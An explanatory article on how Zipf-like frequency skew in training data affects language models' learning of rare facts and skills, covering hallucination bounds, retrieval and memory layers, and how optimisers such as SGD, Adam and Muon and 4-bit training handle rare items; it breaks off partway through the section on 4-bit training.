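# Does Skewed Training Data Help or Hurt Language Models? Zipf's Law, Rare Facts and Reasoning Skills

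## What frequency skew is, and what is disputed

Frequency skew is the uneven rate at which things appear in a body of text, with a few appearing constantly and most hardly ever. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting text one small piece at a time, so they get more practice on common things than on rare ones. Developers can leave the skew alone or flatten it by showing the model rare material more often. Researchers disagree about which produces the better model. Some hold that skew gives models too little training on rare knowledge, and others that the frequent items get learning started and so help with the rare ones.

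### Zipf's law

The skew is usually described by Zipf's law, named after the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described the pattern in the 1930s, though the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup had noticed it earlier. Under this law, if the words of a long text are ranked from most to least frequent, the word of rank i appears with probability proportional to 1/i^α. The Zipf exponent α is close to 1 for ordinary prose, so the second most frequent word appears about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. In the Brown Corpus, roughly a million words of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of the text, "of" about 3.5% and "and" just under 3%.

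A larger α means a steeper skew. At α = 0, every item is equally likely (uniform sampling). The few most frequent items form the head and the many rare ones form the tail, but there is no agreed line between them. For words, *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) mentions a loose convention of drawing the line at ten occurrences per million.

With 1,000 items and α = 1, the probability of drawing item i is 1/i divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000, which is about 7.49. The top item accounts for about 13% of all draws, and the top ten together for about 39%. The last item appears about once in 7,500 draws, compared with once in 1,000 under uniform sampling. In 10,000 draws, the top item appears about 1,300 times, while the last has about a one-in-four chance of never appearing. Sampling uniformly instead gives fewer draws to the 133 most frequent items and more to the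 other 867. A larger exponent makes the skew much stronger. At α = 1.5, the top item alone accounts for 39% of draws, and the last appears about once in 80,000.

Real text follows the law only roughly. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of the law to about 31,000 English texts from Project Gutenberg. The best version passed a statistical test of fit on about 40% of the texts, another on 15%, and the third on almost none. The law fits very rare words especially poorly. In the Gutenberg texts, according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, the exponent is near 1 for common words but above 2 for very rare ones, so rare words are rarer than the simple formula implies.

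### Words, facts, skills and examples

A computer can count words directly, and names are nearly as easy to count. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts country names in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers published their data. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million, and the counts for 215 countries and territories follow a Zipf-like curve. But the argument over training data is mostly about facts and skills, which are much harder to count.

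Here, a fact is something a model has to store because it cannot work it out from other things, such as a stranger's birth date. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowing a fact from remembering a sentence. A model that can only reproduce "Paris is the capital of France" word for word has memorised a string, while a model that knows the fact can use it in any phrasing. This distinction affects how to count the times a model sees a fact. Each appearance of the fact, in any wording, is an exposure. Showing the model an identical passage again is a repetition, which may teach it little beyond the wording.

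The same fact can be worded in many ways, so researchers use proxies to estimate how often it appears. For the question of where Dante was born, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then checked by hand 300 documents found this way, each for a different question. A third contained the answer, and another 27% held something relevant. Some studies use a cruder proxy that does worse, judging an entity rare if it has few entries in Wikidata, a large public database of facts. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared those counts with counts in Dolma, an open training dataset, and found a correlation of only 0.29.

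A skill is an operation that applies to many inputs and combines with other operations. For example, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Power Law*, treat "×3", "+1" and "−4" as three skills in the sum 2 × 3 + 1 − 4. A task that applies several skills in sequence is a composition, and k is the number of steps. Nobody has directly counted the skills in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues suggest that language "may be viewed as" a collection of hidden skills whose frequencies follow a power law (any 1/i^α pattern), but this is still a hypothesis, and they impose the skew themselves in their experiments.

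Whole examples can also be skewed, and their skew differs from that of the skills they use. With 1,000 skills at α = 1, the problem that uses the most common skill in all four steps comes up about once in 3,100 draws, compared with once in a trillion for any particular four-step problem under uniform sampling. So a training set can use a few skills far more often than the rest and still contain few identical examples.

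### How training works

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct token shrinks. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.7 when the probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Training aims to reduce the average loss over the text.

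Language models are trained by gradient descent. A model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each batch of text, the training program calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the loss. These results together form the gradient, which the program uses to shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Both sides of the dispute start from the fact that the loss is an average, so an item that makes up a thousandth of the text contributes, other things equal, a thousandth of the gradient.

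During training, a model's loss can reach a plateau, where it hardly moves for a long stretch and then may drop suddenly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studies this pattern in small models on algorithmic tasks. The term is much older than language models. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) recounts how William Bryan and Noble Harter described plateaus in 1899 among people learning telegraphic code, whose measured speed stood still while they moved from handling letters to handling words. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on invented biographies. The models quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall, then made no visible progress for a long time before they began to attach particular facts to particular people.

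A model can apply a multi-step skill with or without writing out the intermediate steps. To solve 2 × 3 + 1 − 4, for example, it may write down 6, then 7, then 3, which is called a chain of thought. If it must give 3 straight away, the task is called implicit composition, which is usually harder to learn because the training data never show the intermediate results.

### Three meanings of "better"

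The training mix is how often each item appears in training, and the test mix is how often each appears in the test used to score the model. The two can differ, and much of the apparent disagreement about skew comes from differences in the test mix.

Researchers can score a model by its average error on the natural mix, where each item counts as often as it occurs in ordinary text. The head dominates this score. A balanced test instead counts every item equally, however rare it was in training. Image classification has long had the same trouble with rare categories. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) explains that balanced error in that field is the unweighted average of the error rates for each class. Researchers can also measure accuracy on the tail alone. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) describes the common practice of reporting results separately for head,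 middle and tail.

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history, taken by a student equally familiar with both. Suppose the student has 100 hours to study, and the error on each topic falls as 1/n^β, where n is the hours spent on it and β is the learning-curve exponent. The paper writes this exponent as α, but it is unrelated to Zipf's exponent. With β = 1/2, three study plans compare as follows.

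| Hours on European / Chinese history | Error on the real exam | Error with both topics counted equally | Error on Chinese history alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | **12.6%** | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| 50 / 50 | 14.1% | **14.1%** | 14.1% |
| 10 / 90 | 29.5% | 21.1% | **10.5%** |

Each plan does best in one column. How the plans compare also depends on the shape of the learning curve. With β = 1, the 90/10 and 50/50 plans both have 2% error on the real exam.

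The same reversal appears with the 1,000 items. Novikov defines the level of learning as the probability that the learner has already mastered the next situation that comes up. If a single exposure is enough to master an item and nothing is forgotten, then after 1,000 draws at α = 1 a learner can handle about 79% of what comes up in the natural mix, but has seen only a third of the items and 17% of those in the rarer half. Uniform sampling gives 63% on all three measures. The calculation assumes that learning one item never helps with another, which is fair for facts but doubtful for skills. Novikov lists the absence of skill transfer among the model's limitations.

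The gap between measures also appears in real models. *LongTail-Swap* sorts words into bins by frequency and averages models' scores across the bins. The 16 models that Algayres and colleagues tested differed more from one another on rare words than on common ones, a difference that a benchmark built from common words would largely miss. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports that GPT-5's long answers scored 0.74 to 0.88 for factuality on popular entities and 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones.

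### The two positions

The case against skew is that the model sees too little of rare facts to learn them well. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue that common facts produce steady parameter updates, while rare facts produce infrequent, erratic ones that later updates from common material often overwrite. The model can also often lower its loss on a rare fact by guessing something generic. Meanwhile, training keeps repeating common facts long after the model has learned them. The resulting gaps are large. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English, and every model failed to know between 67% and 93% of them in each language. Skew can also slow the learning of comparisons. When Chan and colleagues trained small models to judge which of two countries is larger,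 the models learned faster if all countries appeared equally often. On this view, a developer who can flatten the training mix should do so.

The case for skew is that learning frequent skills first makes rare ones learnable. Wang and colleagues trained models on tasks that combine several skills, and changed only how often each skill appeared. Skewed training consistently beat uniform training, even though the test was uniform. In one task, the model had to combine a series of reorderings of five objects and give the result directly. It failed under uniform sampling but learned the task almost perfectly at α = 1.5. Their explanation is that when all skills are equally frequent, no combination gives a strong enough signal for learning to begin. Frequent skills provide that signal, and once the model has learned them, a problem that contains one rare skill leaves only that skill to learn.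 They accept that rare skills are learned more slowly in the last stage of training, but argue that without frequent skills to learn first, a model may never reach that stage.

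## Why rare facts are lost

The argument that skew costs a model its rare facts runs as follows.

1. A model learns a fact only after some minimum number of exposures.
2. It cannot infer one fact from another, so exposures to other facts do not count.
3. Skewed text gives most facts few exposures.
4. So the model fails to learn most facts.

The conclusion follows only if those few exposures fall short of the minimum. Whether they do depends on the skew and on the sizes of the model and the corpus. A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it when asked, and more exposures may not be the best remedy.

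### How many exposures a fact needs

The number of times a fact must appear in training text before a model can recall it varies between models. For *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked more than 8,900 answers against bibliographic databases. When a model named a real paper, they looked up its citation count, a rough guide to how often the paper comes up in training text. The papers that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model seems to need fewer exposures.

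Smith and colleagues propose that a model stores more concepts than it has independent directions, so the concepts interfere with one another. A fact's signal grows with its frequency, and the model can retrieve the fact once the signal exceeds the interference. Adding parameters reduces the interference. They offer this explanation to motivate the curve they fit, but other explanations would also fit their data. Training in 4-bit arithmetic also increases the number of times a model must see a fact to learn it, as the next section discusses.

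Models can learn something about a word from even one exposure. The *LongTail-Swap* test takes two sentences, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", and swaps their nouns. A model passes if it gives the original sentences a higher probability than the swapped ones, and guessing scores 50%. Algayres and colleagues found that models trained on 10 million words scored 32 percentage points lower on words seen once than on words seen at least 512 times, but their overall scores on words seen once were still above chance. This may be because the pieces of a rare word carry meaning from other words, or because a single update is enough.

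The drop was only 13 points on tests of whether a verb, pronoun or determiner agreed in number with a noun. Agreement is closer to a skill than to a fact because the same rule applies to any noun. Models trained on 100 million words also did better on rare words than models of about the same size trained on 10 million, even when the words had appeared equally often in both corpora. Exposure to other items therefore does help a model learn a rare word.

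### Facts that a model can partly guess

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala call a fact "arbitrary" if a model has to store it and "systematic" if it follows from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) gives the example of comparing decimals. A model that has learned how decimals work can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that pair.

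The exposure argument works for arbitrary facts, but much of what people ordinarily call facts is partly guessable. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 (on logarithmic scales) between a country's area and how often OLMo-2's training text mentions it. A model can therefore do fairly well at picking the larger of two countries by picking the more familiar name, without having stored either area. A test built from such facts will overstate how many rare facts a model has stored. Guessing also causes errors. In an example from Badhe and colleagues, a model predicts "peasant" as the occupation of anyone born in 18th-century France, and is wrong about most of the people anyone would ask about.

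### The seen-once model

The simplest mathematical version of the argument uses the assumption from the earlier example with 1,000 items, that one exposure is enough to master an item for good. The model always gets unseen items wrong. Medvedev and colleagues analyse this case. An item with probability p escapes one draw with probability 1 − p, and escapes all N training draws with probability (1 − p)^N. If the test follows the natural mix, the item also makes up a share p of the questions. Adding up over all items gives

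expected error = Σ p(1 − p)^N

Common items add little to this sum because the model has almost certainly seen them. A single very rare item also adds little because it hardly ever appears in the test, but there are a great many of them.

A rough estimate of how fast the error falls treats items with p above 1/N as known and the rest as unknown. Under Zipf's law, p is proportional to 1/i^α for the item at rank i, so the boundary lies at a rank proportional to N^(1/α). For α above 1, the total probability of all items beyond rank i is proportional to i^(1−α). Substituting the boundary rank gives an error proportional to N^(−1+1/α). Medvedev and colleagues prove this rate for cases where the number of items is at least proportional to N. If the list of items is fixed and finite, enough data eventually covers all of them and the error falls faster.

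At α = 1.5 the error is proportional to 1/N^(1/3). With an unlimited supply of items, the formula gives these values:

| Training draws | Different items seen | Error on the natural mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 140 | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | about 660 | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | about 3,000 | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | about 14,000 | 0.9% |

Ten times more data cuts the error by a little over half and multiplies the number of facts the model knows by 4.6. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a thousand times more data. If the model must see a fact 100 times to learn it, instead of once, the error is about five times as large when N is large, but it falls at the same rate as N grows.

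In this model, a steeper skew makes the natural-mix error fall faster as training data grows, because rare facts also make up less of the test. With a shallower skew of α = 1.1, ten times more data removes only 19% of the error. The faster fall is no help to someone who cares about rare facts for their own sake. The natural mix is also not the best one to train on, even for a natural-mix test, as a later section explains.

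### Recall and frequency in real models

According to Smith and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy on questions rose with the number of relevant training documents, and Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models' own memory was reliable only for popular entities. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms the link between frequency and accuracy in models whose training text is public, which lets researchers count mentions directly. In one such model, Pythia-12B, accuracy tracked the total mentions of an entity more closely than the mentions of the particular name used in the question. This fits the idea that seeing a fact helps a model learn it, whatever the wording.

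The pattern persists in much newer models, though unevenly. Smith and colleagues found that reference quality rose with the number of published works on a topic in 37 of 38 models. An S-shaped curve fitted to 16 of these models, using only parameter count and the number of works, explained 60% of the variation in quality. In this fit, a tenfold increase in parameters raises quality about as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works.

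DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. The fitted curve suggests that closing this gap by size alone would take about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. That estimate is a large extrapolation, because the curve was fitted to models of at most 405 billion parameters. The two topics are also at opposite ends of the frequency range. Across all 24 topics, frequency barely predicted this model's scores, apparently because most were already high. Part of the gap may also be unrelated to exposure, because a topic with 32 works offers few correct references to recall.

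*Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three popularity groups by their number of entries in Wikidata, which is a weak proxy for popularity. It measured recall, the share of the available information that a model gave, and precision, the share of the model's information that was correct. From the least to the most popular group, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 0.24 to 0.39 in recall but only from 0.76 to 0.79 in precision. So it gave less information about obscure entities, but the information it gave was only slightly less accurate. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures. Llama 4 Scout recalled very little about either the least or the most popular group, with recall near 0.08 for both.

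### Stored but hard to recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text, two of them in reverse. For example, a direct question might be "Where did Oasis play their first show?" and a reverse question might be "Which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club?"

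Rarity harms Google's Gemini-3-Pro mostly by making stored facts harder to recall. The model had stored 94.5% of rare facts, defined as those from the least-viewed fifth of pages, and 99.5% of popular facts, those from the most-viewed fifth. When it had to answer immediately, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting it reason first raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

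The original argument fits smaller models better. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor recalled fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Even the largest models may not have stored nearly everything, since many facts are far more obscure than those on Wikipedia's least-viewed pages. The storage test also supplies about a hundred words of context, which may help a model narrow down the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess.

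Later steps can also hide a fact the model has stored. Badhe and colleagues point out that many systems discard low-probability tokens when they generate text, and the right answer to an obscure question may be among them. Training a model to be cautious can also teach it to decline such questions.

### Facts seen once and hallucination

When a model lacks a fact, it often makes up a plausible but false statement, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala linked the rate of hallucination to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

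Facts that appear only once in the training data help estimate how much the model has never seen, because they indicate how many others just missed appearing. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. By this estimate, the chance that the next draw is new is roughly the share of past draws whose item appeared only once. In the seen-once model, the expected share of such draws is Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1). This is the error formula above with one draw fewer, so the two are nearly equal. At α = 1.5, about 94 of the first 1,000 draws are items that appear only once, and the chance that the next draw is new is about 9.4%.

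A model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen, so it cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues treat the model as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and false otherwise. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, minus some correction terms. The classifier must do badly on unseen birthdays, so the model must produce falsehoods.

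For arbitrary facts, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples that concern a question answered only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter in smaller datasets. With the same 20% share, E = 364 and no miscalibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and under 8% for one million.

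The proof assumes that every answer is random and independent of the others, that each fact has one wording, and that the training data contain no errors. It also assumes that test questions come up as often as in training, so the bound applies to the natural mix of questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data are noisy or facts have several wordings.

The assumption about calibration is easier to avoid. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low could reduce its loss by rescaling them. But a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is unavoidable only for base models that fit their training text well. They attribute its persistence in finished products partly to benchmarks. Nine of the ten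 popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for answering "I don't know", so models score better by guessing.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used facts about films to train simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of facts seen only once in training went from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then showed that deliberately miscalibrating a model by repeating some training examples can reduce hallucination. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of fine-tuning cut hallucination by about 40% in T5-Small, a small older language model, though its accuracy when asked for specific facts stopped improving. Two versions of GPT-2 benefited from early repetition but hallucinated more after late repetition.

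Their results also show a benefit of skew. With the number of training examples fixed, more skewed sampling left fewer facts seen only once, and the models hallucinated less. The earlier example with 1,000 items and 1,000 draws shows the same drop in items seen only once, from about 37% of draws under uniform sampling to 21% at α = 1. But free-form generation mostly tests what a model usually talks about, so it hardly tests the rare facts, more of which go unseen under skewed sampling.

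Another objection is that the original proof treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, although some are better than random guesses. This assumption leaves a model almost no chance of a correct discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop it for a limited set of plausible candidates. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' training data ended. Models trained on more facts that appeared only once in the data made more correct discoveries. In their theory, the same probability that produces hallucinations also produces discoveries, and the ratio between the two depends on how plausible the candidates are.

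Rarity does not explain every hallucination, since more exposure to a subject can also give a model more material for plausible mistakes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on a model's real associations with a subject from errors that do not. Errors without such associations made up 94% of answers about the least popular subjects and 34% of answers about the most popular. Errors that drew on real associations rose from 1% to 14%.

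### Storing the tail outside the main weights

If a model stores rare facts poorly in its parameters, developers can keep those facts elsewhere, usually through retrieval. A search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so one document can be enough even if the model learned nothing from it in training. Algayres and colleagues tried a minimal version on small models, placing one training sentence containing the rare word before each test sentence. On the word-meaning test, accuracy for words seen fewer than eight times rose by about 5 points on average. The added sentence usually lowered scores for common words and on the grammar tests, so retrieval is better used selectively.

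Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, store rare facts in extra parameters instead of documents. They grouped 3.2 billion training documents by topic into 16 clusters, then split each cluster into 16, and repeated this until they had four levels, with 65,536 clusters at the finest. Each cluster at the levels in use has its own block of parameters, called a memory. For any question, the system finds the closest cluster at each of these levels and attaches their memories to a small main model. The attached memories add about 10% to the parameters in use, although the full set of memories may be many times larger than the main model.

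The design addresses overwriting as well as capacity, because a memory changes only when the model trains on text from that memory's cluster. Pouransari and colleagues compared the fetched memories with a generic block of the same size that the model used for every question. They measured average accuracy on seven benchmarks that require specific knowledge.

| Main model | No memory | Generic block | Fetched memories |
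|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

The models with memories had trained on twice as much text as those without, so the generic block is the fairer baseline. Fetching the right memory added about 4 points over the generic block.

The gains were much larger on a test of rare facts. The ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number 17% of the time for the chemical elements that appear least often in the training text, while the model with memories did so 83% of the time. Memories were also added to finished models whose parameters stayed frozen. This raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, from 53% to 90% across the elements, but Llama 3.2 1B, which already scored 97%, gained nothing. These results suggest that some rare facts are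 lost because of where the model stores them, and that the training text mentioned them often enough for the model to learn them. But atomic numbers are a single, short list, and the seven benchmarks do not sort their questions by rarity.

Memories also improved accuracy more than a basic retrieval system that searched Wikipedia. In a separate comparison with slightly different test settings, the largest model's specific-knowledge accuracy rose from 46.9% to 49.2% with retrieval and to 52.4% with memories. Retrieval needed about 70% more computation than the plain model, compared with 10% more for memories. Pouransari and colleagues note that a more sophisticated retrieval system could do better. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone for the 410-million-parameter model, which reached 45.7% with both, 44.5% with memories alone and 41.6% with retrieval alone.

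## How the optimiser and numerical precision affect rare items

Two models trained on the same text can learn different numbers of rare items. The difference comes partly from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and partly from the precision of the arithmetic.

### Why plain gradient descent is slow on rare words

As noted earlier, a word's share of the gradient is proportional to its frequency. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the consequence with a toy problem. Suppose each word has a single parameter of its own, and the loss on the word is half the squared distance between that parameter and its ideal value. Word k makes up a share π_k of the text, and the learning rate η multiplies every update. Each step of gradient descent then removes a fraction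 ηπ_k of the remaining distance, so after t steps

distance left = (1 − ηπ_k)^t × starting distance

A higher learning rate η would speed up learning of rare items, but the same rate applies to the most frequent item. If η goes too far above 1/π_1, the updates to that item overshoot and training becomes unstable. In the earlier example of 1,000 items at α = 1, with η = 1/π_1, the top item reaches its ideal value in one step. The tenth item needs 7 steps to halve its distance from its ideal value, and the last needs 693.

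Sign descent avoids the problem by ignoring the size of the gradient. Every parameter moves by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss, so a gradient of 0.0001 has as much effect as one of 0.1. But parameters eventually jump back and forth around their ideal values unless the steps shrink.

Adam, long the standard optimiser for language models, works in a similar way. For each parameter, it keeps running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If a rare word's gradients are all a thousand times smaller, the numerator and denominator both shrink a thousandfold, so the update stays the same size.

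Kunstner and colleagues prove a related result for cross-entropy, in a simplified setting where words share no parameters. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on word k is proportional to 1/(π_k t), where π_k is the word's frequency and t is training time. Since π_k t is proportional to the number of exposures, a rare word needs about as many exposures as a common one to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at the same rate for every word, so a rare word needs fewer exposures than a common one. Neither method can teach a model an item that never appears in the training data.

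### The 2024 experiments

In their main experiment, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on Wikipedia text. They sorted words by frequency into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the text. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten. Because rare words together make up much of the text, the average loss also fell slowly under SGD.

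The researchers then created the same skew in images, where SGD usually does well. On a standard set of handwritten digits, both optimisers drove the loss to zero. The researchers then added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by copying digits and putting a barcode in the corner. These rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. These runs used the whole dataset at every step, so the failure was not caused by small batches missing the rare classes. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD.

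Skew alone does not always slow gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues point out that if the examples barely overlap, a model can learn each one independently, and gradient descent fits all classes quickly. They do not claim that skew is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

### How training time grows with the vocabulary

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) calculates how many steps each method needs as the vocabulary grows. A bigram model predicts the next word from the current word alone. To keep the calculation manageable, the analysis replaces cross-entropy with squared error and uses all the data at every step. In the table, d is the vocabulary size and ε is the share of the initial error that remains at the end.

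| Zipf exponent | Steps under gradient descent | Steps under sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| α below 1/2 | grow as d^α | do not grow with d |
| α between 1/2 and 1 | grow as d^α | grow as √d |
| α = 1 | grow as d^(1−ε) | grow as √d |
| α above 1 | do not grow with d | grow as √d |

At α = 1, which is close to ordinary text, words ranked 100 to 1,000 make up about as much of the text as words ranked 1,000 to 10,000. After t steps, gradient descent has learned what follows roughly the 2t most frequent words, so each tenfold increase in training removes only the same amount of error. The tail would make up too little of the text to affect the average error if the skew were much steeper, and with a shallower skew the rarest words would be closer in frequency to the most common ones. At α = 1 the tail is both slow to learn and a large part of the error, which Kunstner and Bach call the worst case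 for gradient descent.

For a vocabulary of 32,000 words, their formulas imply that cutting the error to a tenth takes about 5,700 steps of gradient descent or 210 of sign descent. With a vocabulary ten times larger, gradient descent would need about 8 times as many steps and sign descent about 3 times as many. The formulas become exact only for very large vocabularies, but they came close to the measured curves on web text with a 32,000-token vocabulary.

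For α above 1, the table favours gradient descent, but only on the average error, which the head then dominates.

### Other reasons for Adam's advantage

More recent experiments show that skewed frequencies are neither necessary nor sufficient for Adam to beat SGD. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on human DNA, using a vocabulary of five symbols that occur about equally often. SGD still ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. When they repeated one of the skewed image experiments from 2024 with a newer network design and a cap on the size of the gradient, the gap between the optimisers shrank by about 93%.

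Batch size also affects how SGD compares with Adam. In most of the settings Zhang and colleagues tried, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD can train language models as well as Adam on the same amount of text if the batches are small enough and the other settings are well chosen.

These comparisons use average training loss, which doesn't show whether SGD learned the rare items equally well. One result from Zhang and colleagues supports the frequency explanation for text. In a 50-million-parameter language model, using Adam only for the output layer closed 69% of the gap, and using it only for the input embeddings closed 33%. These are the layers where each word has its own parameters.

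### Muon and stored facts

Adam rescales the update to each parameter separately. This suits a word with its own parameters, but a model spreads each fact over many parameters that also hold other facts, so Adam may not balance learning across facts. Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales the update to a whole weight matrix at once.

A weight matrix can store a fact as a link from one vector to another, for example from the vector for "capital of France" to the vector for "Paris". The gradient is a sum of these links, each weighted by the fact's frequency and by how far the model still is from the right answer. Muon splits the gradient into perpendicular directions and gives them all the same strength. If every fact has its own direction, the model learns rare and common facts at the same rate.

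*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared SGD, Adam and Muon by training a model with 160 million parameters on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. How often each person appeared followed a power law. The model learned the most frequent people almost perfectly with all three optimisers. On the rarest people, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

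In a separate experiment on web text, replacing Adam with Muon throughout the model lowered the validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) from 3.92 to 3.57. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention weights that carry content forward, where earlier research locates stored facts, gave 94% of that improvement. Using it only for the attention weights that determine which words the model draws on gave 9%.

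*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates in theory how large Muon's advantage over gradient descent could be. It assumes that the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, that some training labels are wrong, and that frequencies follow a power law with α above 1. After T steps of Muon, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to 1/T², apart from logarithmic factors. Under gradient descent it falls no faster than 1/T^(1−1/α), the same exponent that the seen-once model gives for the amount of data. At α = 1.5, cutting this loss to a tenth takes about three times as many steps with Muon and at least about a thousand times as many with gradient descent.

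A model that uses perpendicular vectors can store only as many facts as its vectors have dimensions. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random vectors, which can overlap and so allow many more facts. With d dimensions and a very large batch, a single step of Muon stores roughly the d^(1+1/(2α)) most frequent facts, while a single step of SGD stores roughly the d^(1/(2α)) most frequent. For d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, that is about 10,000 facts for Muon and 10 for SGD, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

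Muon's advantage over SGD depends on batch size, because a batch of B examples contains few facts beyond about rank B^(1/α). In the same example, Muon and SGD store about the same number of facts up to a batch of about 32. Beyond that, larger batches don't help SGD, but they help Muon up to about a million examples. Kim and colleagues also find, in a simplified analysis of several steps, that SGD starts slowly but then approaches the maximum capacity at the same rate as Muon. So Muon's benefit for rare facts should be largest early in training.

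### Four-bit training

Developers can make training cheaper by using fewer bits for each number, but this makes rounding errors larger. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) compares BF16, a common 16-bit format, with NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA. In NVFP4, each number takes one of at most 16 values, and each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor.

Lu and Zhang invented people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer, and divided them into nine equal groups, whose members appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times in training. In one experiment, the models trained only on these biographies. In the other, biographies of 20,000 people made up 7.2% of a billion tokens of mostly educational web text. After training, they gave the models the beginning of a sentence about a person and checked whether the models completed it correctly.

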